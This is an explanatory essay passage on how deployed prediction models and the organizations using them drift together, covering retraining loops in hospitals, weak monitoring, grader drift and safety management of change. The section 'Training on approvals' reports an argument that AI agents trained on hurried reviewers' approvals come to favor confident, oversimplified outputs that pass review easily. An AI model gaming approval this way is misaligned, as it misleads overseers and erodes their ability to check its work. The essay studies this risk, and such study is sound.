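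Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. Its predictions would prove exactly right in a test, although one default in fifteen happens only because of them. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty satisfies certain mathematical conditions and small changes to the model have a limited effect on the data. Otherwise retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that update a model continually. But a stable model may still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

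In medicine, a prediction can prevent its own outcome or bring it about. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second, harmful case with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance of survival is at least 10% according to a model. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. When engineers retrain the model, all the transplant patients in the recent records went without ECMO, and the predicted survival for such patients falls to 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it.

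Their other example is a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record contains a high risk score but no drop in blood pressure, as it would after a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, and doctors may stop trusting a tool that is helping them. Balcarcel and colleagues offer both cases as illustrations and did not measure either loop in a hospital.

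Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but these tumors respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner as a result, and the model distinguishes long from short survival better than before.

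In the bank's equation, ε is negative when a prediction makes its outcome less likely. If ε is −0.2, a prediction of 70% leads to an actual rate of 66%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 66%, people do less to prevent the outcome, and the rate rises to 66.8%. With more retraining, both numbers settle at about 66.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. Organizational drift breaks this assumption. If staff gradually stop acting on the warnings, ε moves from −0.2 to 0 and the actual rate returns to 70%. The model still predicts 66.7%, so it now underestimates the rate, though neither the model nor the underlying risk has changed.

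### What a retrained model learns

Engineers usually respond to model drift by retraining, which can build the effects of past predictions into the next model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. They changed some outcomes in real records to imitate what would have happened if doctors had used a model. If the model correctly flagged a patient who died, and the simulated staff acted successfully, the researchers changed the death to a survival but left the patient's alarming test results in the record. They call this a label inversion.

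The researchers varied the staff's behavior with two rates. The intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that staff act on. The effective intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that staff act on and where acting prevents the outcome. The researchers tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. An effective rate of 0.05 could describe staff who act on one correct warning in ten and prevent the outcome in half of those cases.

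The simulation had three scenarios:

- **Retraining.** The researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a model that predicts death in intensive care after each period of use.
- **A later model.** A New York hospital group used a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. Engineers then built a mortality model from the resulting records.
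- **Two models at once.** The kidney and mortality models ran together. When staff acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the other prediction became out of date.

The figures in the table come from the preprint of *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. The main results use a threshold low enough to catch 90% of patients with the outcome, so a worse model raised more false alarms. For two models at once, the study reports effective accuracy instead of specificity, which is the share of all predictions that were both correct and still valid.

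| | Measure | No use | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (average over all retrainings) | Specificity | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| A later mortality model | Specificity | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| Two at once, mortality model | Effective accuracy | 49% | 49% | 35% |
| Two at once, kidney model | Effective accuracy | 45% | 44% | 33% |

Light and heavy use mean effective intervention rates of 0.05 and 0.5 in the specificity rows, and intervention rates of 0.1 and 0.75 in the other rows. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published results as relative losses of 9% to 39% in specificity after one retraining, 8% to 15% for the later model, and 1% to 28% in effective accuracy for two models at once.

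Specificity falls because the retrained model learns that patients with alarming results often survive, so it gives them lower scores. The threshold must then be lowered to catch 90% of deaths, and more patients who were never in danger score above it. The later mortality model had the same problem indirectly. Its training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury, and heavy use of the kidney model turned 185 of those deaths into survivals.

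The 39% loss is the least reliable figure. It reflects a fall in specificity from 44% to 27% after one retraining at the lowest rate of use, but 44% was already far below the 60% average, so specificity must have varied widely between periods. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had cleared, and that 1% of those correctly cleared would die as a result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. If the model catches 90 of them, using it at a rate of 0.05 saves four or five. If it also clears 44% of the 900 who would have survived, neglect kills about four. At light use, neglect could therefore change about as many outcomes as successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining can impair a model even without neglect, but the light-use figures for retraining include the effects of neglect.

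Each simulation also kept the intervention rate constant, so none covers the combined drift that might occur in a real hospital, where staff could follow the model more closely each year or gradually stop following it. The researchers tried marking the patients whose care the model had influenced, or leaving them out of the training data, but neither fully restored performance. They recommend that hospitals record which predictions staff act on.

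Later work suggests that retraining can still help. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports simulations in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones after shifts like the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites research on feedback loops in which retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone. A model has to be updated when an epidemic changes which patients arrive and how ill they are. But a successful warning changes a patient's outcome without making the original condition less dangerous. The records may not distinguish these two kinds of change, and Davis and colleagues warn that updates can therefore remove useful signals.

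These effects are difficult to measure in real care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) proposes comparing patients on either side of a treatment threshold, even while the model or threshold changes. It also warns that updating too early or too often can make a model follow random noise. The review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that models in clinical use may lack an updating strategy. If hospitals never update these models, they avoid the retraining loop, but the models remain exposed to every other change in their data.

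Retraining can also build organizational drift into a model. Suppose the insurer records a claim as sound whenever a clerk pays it. Of 100 false claims that reach the clerks, careful clerks catch 80, and the other 20 are recorded as sound. If hurried clerks catch only 40, the other 60 are recorded as sound. A model retrained on these records learns to give similar claims low scores, so the company pays more of them without a clerk seeing them. A test based on the same records would count those payments as correct.

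### Training on approvals

Developers of language models use human judgment more directly, commonly by asking people to rate a model's outputs and training it to produce highly rated ones. Many also evaluate AI agents by how users respond to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor oversight could enter training this way. A tired reviewer approves an agent's plan because the explanation reads well, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training then favors confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without much thought, and oversight weakens further.

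Suppose careful reviewers approve 90% of sound work and 10% of faulty work, so being correct raises a model's chance of approval by 80 percentage points. If hurried reviewers approve 95% of sound work and 65% of faulty work, being correct raises it by only 30 points. If a fluent summary also raised the approval rate of faulty work by 30 points, training would reward the summary as much as getting the work right.

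So far, the case for this loop is mostly theoretical. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as "potential" in a position paper and cite measurements of some of its parts, such as research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of coding agents' work over time, which also fits the argument, though better code could explain it too. No study seems to have traced approvals from weakened review into training and measured the resulting model.

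The loop also depends on whether suppliers train on approvals and, if they do, whether they first check them against independent tests. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving toward training on feedback from AI models. This could weaken the loop, but it would also give careful human reviewers less influence over what the model learns.

### Workarounds that outlast the fault

People who adapt to a faulty model may keep their new habits after the supplier repairs it. Suppose an update makes the insurer's model give high scores to nearly all roof claims. After a few days of false alarms, the clerks stop looking at the scores for roofs. The supplier fixes the fault a month later, but the clerks don't notice because they no longer look at those scores.

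A setting changed to correct a fault can also stay in place after the fault is gone. If a breast-screening service raised its model's threshold because a machine upgrade had tripled recalls, and a later upgrade reversed the effect, the model would miss cancers until someone lowered the threshold. Zillow's add-ons, which reportedly remained after its forecasts were no longer low, may be a real example.

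The evidence for this link is thin, and no study seems to have measured how long workarounds last after a model is repaired. Davis and colleagues do treat bringing back a repaired model as a separate problem. The makers of one surgical risk calculator announce updates in a banner and ask users to report concerns, but Davis and colleagues think a hospital bringing back a paused model may need to give more explanation than fits in a banner. Users can also start to distrust a model that isn't faulty. For example, Balcarcel and colleagues' sepsis model seems inaccurate because the treatment works.

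### Which links damp drift and which reinforce it

A feedback loop damps drift if it pushes back against the original change, and reinforces drift if it pushes further in the same direction. In the bank's equation, the loop multiplies the original effect by 1/(1 − ε). The effect grows by a quarter if ε is 0.2, doubles if ε is 0.5, and shrinks by a sixth if ε is −0.2. A reinforcing loop can still settle if ε is below 1. Nobody seems to have measured an equivalent of ε for a whole organization and its model.

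New record systems, codes and equipment shift the model's inputs, and the model stays less accurate until someone repairs it. This becomes a loop only if the model's errors also change how people work. The loop damps the drift if reviewers respond to more errors by checking more carefully, or if nurses complain and the hospital pauses the alerts. It reinforces the drift if reviewers respond to more false alarms by paying less attention.

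When predictions bring about the outcomes they predict, engineers who retrain the model on those outcomes reinforce its drift. Training on decisions that clerks made in a hurry also reinforces drift, and training on careless approvals would too. Predictions that prevent the outcomes they warn of tend to dampen the change in scores, but this can still harm patients, because a retrained model may give lower scores to the people its warnings have been saving. A workaround limits the damage while the model is faulty but prolongs it after the model is repaired.

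Organizational drift can also turn a link that damps drift into one that reinforces it. Clerks who independently investigate high-scoring claims supply corrections that the company can use to retrain the model. If they start to accept the scores without checking, the company retrains the model on the model's own earlier output, recorded as the clerks' decisions.

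## Why model monitoring misses combined drift

The engineers who run the insurer's model probably monitor it, perhaps with charts they check every morning. If the model and the claims desk drift together, every chart could still look normal, because some charts cover only the model and others combine the model and the staff in a single number.

### What a typical monitor computes

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications. In the basic design it describes, a program copies a model's inputs and predictions, calculates statistics from them, and looks for deviations from expected behavior. At the claims desk, the program would compare this week's claims with earlier ones to detect data drift. It would also track outputs, such as the average score and the share of claims above the threshold. Once the correct answers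 (labels) arrived, it would calculate accuracy. The clerks record their decisions in the same software, so the program could also report the override rate with almost no extra work.

Naveed and colleagues explain that labels are often unavailable while a model is running, so engineers use drift in the inputs and predictions as a stand-in for accuracy. This works well for sudden technical faults. If the Boston intensive care units had been using a model when they changed record systems, a monitor would have detected the empty heart-rate column on the first day. Slow changes and changes in what the staff do are harder to detect this way.

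### Moving baselines

A common measure of data drift, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides an input into bins, such as ranges of claim amount. If p is the share of recent cases in a bin and q is the share of baseline cases in the same bin, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all the bins. The index is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule for reading it: below 0.1 there is no substantial change, from 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and above 0.25 a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper level at 0.2.

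When the hailstorm raises roof claims from a tenth of the queue to half, the PSI for type of claim is 0.88, far above any of these levels. But the result depends on the baseline. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers often compare one recent period with another, such as this week with last week. If the insurer's baseline is the previous four weeks, storm claims soon become part of it, and the PSI falls from 0.88 in the first week of the storm to 0.42 in the second, 0.17 in the third and 0.04 in the fourth. The alarm therefore stops after three weeks, whether or not anyone has dealt with the roof claims.

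A gradual change may never set off the alarm. Suppose claim amounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of €400. The average starts at €2,000 and rises by €20, or 0.05 standard deviations, each week. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the PSI is d². The previous four weeks are on average 2.5 weeks before the current one, so d is always 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, and the PSI stays at 0.016.

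| Weeks since launch | Average claim | PSI against previous four weeks | PSI against launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €2,080 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| 6 | €2,120 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 7 | €2,140 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| 10 | €2,200 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 52 | €3,040 | 0.016 | 6.76 |

The index passes the alarm level of 0.1 in week 7 if current claims are compared with the launch data. If they are compared with the previous four weeks instead, it never reaches a sixth of that level, even though the average claim rises by half within a year. These figures use the exact curves. Sorting the claims into ten equal bins lowers the smaller values by about 4%, but the alarm still comes in week 7.

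Engineers have good reasons to move the baseline. Claims vary with the seasons, and a comparison with launch data would set off an alarm every week from week 7 onward. According to the survey by Leest and colleagues, engineers already suffer from alert fatigue because thresholds are poorly calibrated and statistical tests produce too many alerts. An engineer who has investigated an alarm and found nothing wrong may therefore replace the baseline with recent data. Each replacement can be reasonable, but the monitor no longer measures the total change. Alaska Airlines extended its greasing intervals in a similar way, and each extension looked modest next to the one before.

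The alarm levels are also less reliable than they look, because *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* cites research showing that the appropriate level depends on the number of cases and bins. With ten bins and 100 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18, so a small office would get alarms when nothing had changed. With 10,000 claims, chance adds only about 0.002. A fixed baseline and a suitable alarm level would let monitoring catch slow data drift, but only in the model's inputs.

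### Override rates that stay flat

The override rate can also miss combined drift, even though it counts what reviewers do with the model's outputs. In the earlier example, the model's errors doubled and the catch rate halved, so reviewers corrected 32 of 1,000 outputs both before and after. If they never change a correct output, the override rate stays at 3.2% while missed errors rise sixfold.

The override rate is then the error rate times the catch rate (e · c), and many pairs of rates give the same product.

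| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Catch rate | Overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| 80 | 40% | 32 | 48 |
| 160 | 20% | 32 | 128 |

Missed errors equal wrong outputs minus overrides. While the override rate stays flat, every additional model error gets through.

A limit on staff time can make e and c move in exact inverse proportion. If correcting an output takes 15 minutes of paperwork, and the desk has eight hours for corrections per 1,000 outputs, reviewers can correct at most 32. They will correct about 32 whether the model gets 40 or 160 wrong, so the process will look steady to a manager who checks the chart.

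A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous as the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found. If the rate falls and the manager assumes the model has improved, cutting review time will seem sensible.

The supervisor's sample, which is meant to reveal missed errors, understates their rise because the desk has also cut the share of accepted outputs it rechecks. At launch, a supervisor who rechecked one accepted output in twenty would find about two errors for every 5,000 outputs the model produced. After both kinds of drift, a supervisor who rechecks one in fifty would find about five. Missed errors have risen sixfold, while the number found has risen by a factor of 2.4. With counts this small, a change from two one month to five the next could easily be chance.

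### Labels from people who defer to the model

Accuracy figures would settle the question if the labels were independent of the model, but a company often takes its labels from the same reviewers. If the insurer treats a clerk's final decision as the correct answer, an output counts as wrong only when a clerk has changed it. The measured accuracy is then

measured accuracy = 1 − e · c

which is 100% minus the override rate. The two charts on the engineers' screen would contain the same information, one of them upside down. In the example, both would stay flat, with measured accuracy at 96.8% while true accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

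Measured accuracy can even rise. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 30% as the model's errors double, reviewers correct only 24 outputs in 1,000, and measured accuracy goes up to 97.6%. This happens whenever the catch rate falls by a larger factor than the errors rise. Even a careful clerk who sees a score of 0.1 before opening a file may read an ambiguous estimate as sound and record it that way.

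Choosing which cases to check creates another distortion. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace it to research on medical tests, where it is called verification bias. Patients who test positive are more likely to have a biopsy, so doctors are more likely to miss the disease in patients who test negative.

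Suppose 100 false claims arrive and the model flags 60. Clerks investigate every flagged claim, and a supervisor rechecks one in twenty of the unflagged claims, finding 2 of the 40 false ones. The company now knows of 62 false claims, so the model appears to detect 97% of them. Later, drift reduces the number flagged to 40, and the supervisor has cut the sample to one in fifty, which finds an average of 1.2 of the 60 unflagged false claims. The company now knows of 41.2 false claims, and the model still appears to detect 97%. The true detection rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the smaller sample hides the loss, even if every investigation reaches the right answer.

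A prediction can also help create its own label. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if a model has rated them as likely to return. They call this a circular definition, since the readmission then confirms the prediction. No study seems to have measured how much deference or selective checking inflates accuracy figures in a working organization, so these calculations show only that the effect is possible.

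### Graders who change their standards

Many tasks given to language models have no single correct answer. To monitor a model that summarizes claims, the insurer would have people or a second language model grade a sample of summaries, but the grader's standards can drift as well.

A human grader who sees the same omission in every summary may stop marking it as a fault, much as NASA's engineers came to regard recurring damage as normal. New graders learn what counts as acceptable from colleagues whose standards have already loosened. When the grader is a model, a vendor update can change it overnight. Suppose 90% of the summaries are sound, and the grader passes 95% of sound summaries and 10% of faulty ones. The score, meaning the share of all summaries that pass, is 86.5%. Then the share of sound summaries falls to 85%, and an update makes the grader pass 97% of sound summaries and 40%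 of faulty ones. The score rises to about 88.5%.

Companies often check a model grader by comparing its verdicts with a person's. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, shows how little their agreement can mean. Two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time and detect nothing. In a less extreme example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and disagree on the remaining 10. They agree on 90%, but since each passes 90 items, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, is

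κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Kappa measures only agreement. If human graders have become lenient and engineers adjust the model grader to match them, the two could have a high kappa and still miss the same defects. Faulty outputs are also rare, so a sample drawn from ordinary use is a poor test of a grader. In another of Jarmak's examples, a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample that deliberately includes 40 defects, each miss lowers the rate by only 2.5 points, but the engineer then has to reweight the results to estimate how often the grader errs in ordinary use.

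A team can detect grader drift by keeping a few hundred old outputs with agreed verdicts and having the grader mark them again every few months. The outputs haven't changed, so a consistent shift in the marks must come from the grader. This works less well with human graders who remember the old cases, or who take more care over a batch they recognize as a test.

### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

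When staff act on a prediction, they can change the outcome that the monitor uses to judge it, a problem called performativity. Feng and colleagues designed monitors for this situation, using a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days later or sends the patient home without one.

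A simple monitor would track the positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who return. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, half of whom would return without a follow-up, and a follow-up halves the risk. If doctors schedule follow-ups for 80 of them, 30 patients return. If doctors later lose interest and schedule only 20 follow-ups, 45 patients return. The positive predictive value rises from 30% to 45%, so the model appears to have improved, although its predictions are the same and more patients are coming back ill.

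Feng and colleagues therefore monitor a causal quantity: how well the model predicts what would happen to patients under a particular treatment, including patients who received the other one. They consider three criteria. The loosest requires the model's average predictive value to stay above a set level. A stricter one requires this separately for chosen groups of patients. The strictest requires that predicted risks be no more extreme than the true risks for any group, within a small tolerance. A hospital could test each criterion either with ordinary data, in which doctors choose the treatment, or by randomizing the treatment, which makes six designs.

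The first two criteria depend on weighting. If high-risk patients have a one-in-ten chance of going home without a follow-up, each one who does is counted as ten patients, to represent the nine others whose untreated outcome nobody will observe. The hospital knows these chances if it randomized treatment, because it set them, but with ordinary data it must estimate them and accept further assumptions.

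| What the monitor checks | If treatment is randomized | If doctors choose the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive value | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, plus complete records of what drives both treatment and outcome, and an initial period for learning how doctors choose |
| Predictive value in chosen groups | As above | As above |
| Overconfident risks in any group | No further assumption | Complete records of what drives both treatment and outcome |

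Some of these assumptions conflict with ordinary use. Doctors tend to follow a model more closely the more accurate it is, until some patients have almost no chance of getting the other treatment. A hospital also can't confirm from its data that the records are complete, since a doctor may have noticed something that nobody wrote down.

Organizational drift undermines the weights in particular. If the chance of going home without a follow-up rises from 10% to 40% after the initial period, each such patient should count as 2.5 patients but is still counted as 10. Feng and colleagues therefore pair this design with a second monitor for changes in how doctors assign treatment. Few other monitoring designs measure staff behavior. Their test for overconfident risks needs no weights, so it still works if treatment patterns change. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean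 that the model has deteriorated or that it was never accurate for some small group.

In simulations, each design had to detect a sudden change after the 500th patient. Each used a cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls from a target until the total crosses a limit. Because the target is fixed, a slow decline adds to the total instead of shifting the baseline. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Among the sound designs, the overconfidence test was consistently the best at detecting the change. Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up and slowed detection when the change affected those without one.

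The twelve main settings varied which patients changed and by how much, while the doctors' habits stayed the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that further simulations could test changes in doctors' trust and updates to the model, and they note that many of the possible biases they list could vary over time for these reasons. It is therefore unknown how well the designs would cope with combined drift.

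Randomizing is easier for some organizations than others. The insurer could fully investigate a random share of low-scoring claims, losing only time and money. A hospital could hardly send high-risk patients home at random, though it could randomize treatment for patients when doctors consider either choice reasonable.

### What monitors leave out

Most monitoring methods use only a model's inputs, its predictions and, where available, the labels, according to the survey by Leest and colleagues. They call everything else context, which describes two kinds of system. The natural system is the world that produces the data. The technical system is the software around the model, including the policies that turn predictions into decisions, so the insurer's new threshold would fit there. Neither category mainly covers how thoroughly people check the outputs.

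Even when engineers use context, they may not record it where others can easily find it. The survey describes rules based on an engineer's judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The reasons for such rules are often recorded only in chat messages and personal notes. When that engineer leaves, the next one inherits the alert without knowing what it was meant to detect.

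In their later paper, Leest and colleagues propose maps of cause and effect that would help an engineer trace a shift to its source. In their example, a company uses one model to predict which customers may leave and another to choose a promotion for each. If the business team changes its policy on whom to contact, the promotion model receives a different group of customers. An engineer who looked only at that model would see data drift, but could use the map to trace it to the policy. The paper is a proposal with invented scenarios, and the method works best for changes that are recorded in software. The map could include the manager's new threshold because it is a setting, but a clerk can stop opening photographs without changing any setting.

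People who monitor AI systems recognize this gap. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the American standards agency NIST. They sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors, meaning how people interact with a system, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the researchers suggest that the subject may be relatively underexplored.

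Workshop participants wanted to know how to document "interpretive drift", their term for users changing their behavior as a result of using AI systems, and felt that people were not thinking enough about feedback between the human layer and the system. Others asked more basic questions, such as whether anyone had established a performance baseline and who was responsible for acting on what a monitor found. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, which company monitors do not cover. Participants expected user feedback to be biased, because most people would ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users would reply.

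Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure what companies monitor, so their report is better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of how common each gap is. NIST's other recent work on continuous monitoring is a mathematical proof about security, announced in June (NIST, 2026).

### A small count of silent failures

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to count how often monitoring misses a failure. Evaluation blindness means that a system is failing while every measurement in use looks the same as when it works. The blindness is incidental if an available signal would reveal the failure but nobody monitors it, and structural if no calculation on the available signals could reveal it. The flat override rate is structural blindness for a company that records only overrides, because the healthy desk and the failing one have the same rate.

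Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All five failures of evaluation systems were silent, compared with none of the four infrastructure failures. This pattern is plausible, since a crashed server, unlike a faulty test, produces error messages.

The 53% is a weak estimate. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 37% to 68%, and the sample is far from random because most incidents came to light through courts, regulators or the press. The true share could be higher, because failures that nobody discovered are missing, or lower, because minor faults that an alert caught quickly rarely become public. One person labeled all the incidents. A second person agreed on all 20 in a subsample, but also wrote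 one of the studies the paper relies on. The sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software. The paper is also inconsistent about which category of failure is always silent, naming operational failures in the abstract and evaluation failures in the results.

The count provides very little evidence about combined drift. Only four of the 36 incidents were cases of model drift, and two of those were silent. The category closest to organizational drift, failures in procedures and monitoring coverage, contains no real incidents, only six composites that Bajaj constructed and left out of the 53%. The paper also describes a more specific case from a study of AI agents. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation periods, so an accuracy chart would have looked steady, while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor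 of 6.5.

### Fixed tests and independent samples

An engineer could reasonably reply that good monitoring already includes tests that the staff can't influence. One is the insurer's monthly test on old claims, where a drop in accuracy can only come from the model or the software around it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend this kind of test across updates for language models used in general office work, and want companies to report how much work reaches human reviewers. Where an API returns log probabilities, tracking them is a cheaper way to detect a change in the model.

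A fixed test is good at detecting silent updates, but it can't detect data drift because its claims never change. It can also mislead when concept drift makes the old answers wrong. If 50 of 1,000 test claims have repair estimates that used to look padded and are now ordinary, a model that has correctly learned the new prices loses five percentage points, while an outdated model keeps its score.

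The company can solve this problem by drawing recent claims at random and having experts investigate them without seeing the model's score or the clerk's decision. It can then compare the experts' findings with the scores and decisions to estimate the model's error rate, the catch rate and the missed-error rate together. This would expose the combined drift that a flat override rate hides.

The main obstacle is the experts' time. In a sample of 1,000 claims at launch, they would find about 40 model errors, of which the clerks had caught about 32. That would put the catch rate at 80%, to within about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 40%. At 12 minutes a claim, the sample would take 200 hours, and a proper investigation would probably take longer. A sample of 100 would take only 20 hours but would contain only about four errors, so a single one would move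 the catch rate by 25 points. The company could save effort by planting claims with known errors in the queue, but these would measure only how well clerks catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

An independent sample also covers only the claims on the list the company draws it from. If the list contains only private claims, the sample will miss the business claims that the neighboring department has begun to score. While the model is running, the sample also won't reveal that the clerks can no longer judge a claim without it. And if clerks learn which week the experts will sample, they may open the photographs just for that week.

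## Why safety management misses combined drift

If independent experts checked a random sample of claims, the insurer would learn that its model and its checks have both changed, but someone first has to see a reason to pay for the sample. In many companies, that would be the job of the safety management staff who review hazards, approve changes, investigate incidents and arrange audits. They should be able to notice what the engineers' charts leave out, because their work covers staff as well as equipment. But most of their procedures start when somebody proposes a change or reports an incident, and drift can go on for years without either.

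### Management of change

Management of change is the rule that a company must review a defined change for safety before making it. At a chemical plant, an engineer who wants to replace a pump or alter a procedure describes the change on a form. Specialists from other departments look for hazards it could create, and an authorized manager approves or rejects it. After approval, the company updates its instructions and trains its staff before starting the equipment. According to *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a change may affect distant parts of a plant, so the reviewers should consider all of it.

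The procedure depends on someone inside the company knowing that they are about to change something. The manager who raised the claims desk's threshold knew they were making a change, though many companies would treat a threshold as an ordinary setting. The clerks gradually skipped more photographs without ever proposing to stop opening them, so their new practice had no clear starting date. The supplier made its change on a definite day, but its staff don't fill in the insurer's forms, and the hailstorm did not result from anyone's decision.

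American rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals also exempt a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the original design specification, from review. The exemption saves a plant from holding a review every time it replaces a worn gasket, but it can also let through a part that matches the specification on paper and behaves differently in use. A new model under an old name looks much like a replacement in kind to a customer.

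Even planned changes may not be reviewed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that companies too often skip the review procedure or carry it out without rigor.

### A catalyst that nobody retested

An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, followed something very like a silent vendor update. In June 2014 the plant stopped briefly to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. To restart it, operators warmed the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, as they had done many times before. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the pellets. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, this belief came from a 1977 test with the catalyst then in use.

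The catalyst had changed since then. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists among the root causes that the supplier did not explicitly report the new formulation and that the plant did not retest it. The ethylbenzene reacted with the new pellets, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The explosion threw sections of the reactor 250 meters.

Working practices had changed too. IChemE's list includes changes to the startup procedure that nobody had reviewed. Leveson adds that operators without the necessary experience had written the startup instructions, and that safety engineers never checked them. During the restart the operators saw alarms and pressure swings, but they expected these and thought them normal. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion,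 so somebody in the company had probably seen the warning.

Shell could at least have tested the new pellets before loading them, but a company that rents a model receives no delivery to test and may not know that the supplier has replaced anything.

### Creeping change

Engineers in the process industry call the changes that management of change misses "creeping change". The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines it as a build-up of small changes that are gradual, unseen and unplanned, but that together can be significant. Its examples include ageing equipment, new owners, loss of skills and changes in culture. They also include a large number of approved changes whose combined effect is unclear, so a company can drift even if it follows its change procedure every time.

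The standard example of creeping change is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, minutes after refueling in the air. The number of fuel leaks on the aircraft had been rising, but nobody had noticed the trend. The Chemical Engineer's *A new hazard identification methodology can identify creeping changes* explains that companies often do no hazard study when change is this gradual.

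Requiring a review only for large changes doesn't help much, because small changes add up. Suppose the insurer requires a safety review for any cut of more than 25% in the supervisor's sample. The supervisor could cut the sample by 20% four times, from 5% of automatic payments to about 2%, and shrink it by about 60% in total without a review.

The Energy Institute recommends a one-day workshop in which people from different disciplines, including operations and maintenance, use a list of keywords to recall what has changed. Updating a full hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which examines how a plant could deviate from its design, typically takes days or weeks. The developers tried the workshop at a power station, a gas import terminal and an offshore gas store. Even at a site that had just updated its HAZOP, the workshop found problems, some of them caused by recent repairs to other problems.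 These trials are good evidence that the workshop turns up overlooked changes, but they did not measure whether it prevents accidents.

The workshop is mainly meant to find "unknown knowns", changes that an organization should be aware of but has overlooked. It would help with half of the insurer's problem, because the clerks know that they have stopped opening photographs and might admit it if they didn't expect to be punished. But if the supplier has replaced the model without telling the insurer, nobody in the room will know about it.

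### What incident reports record

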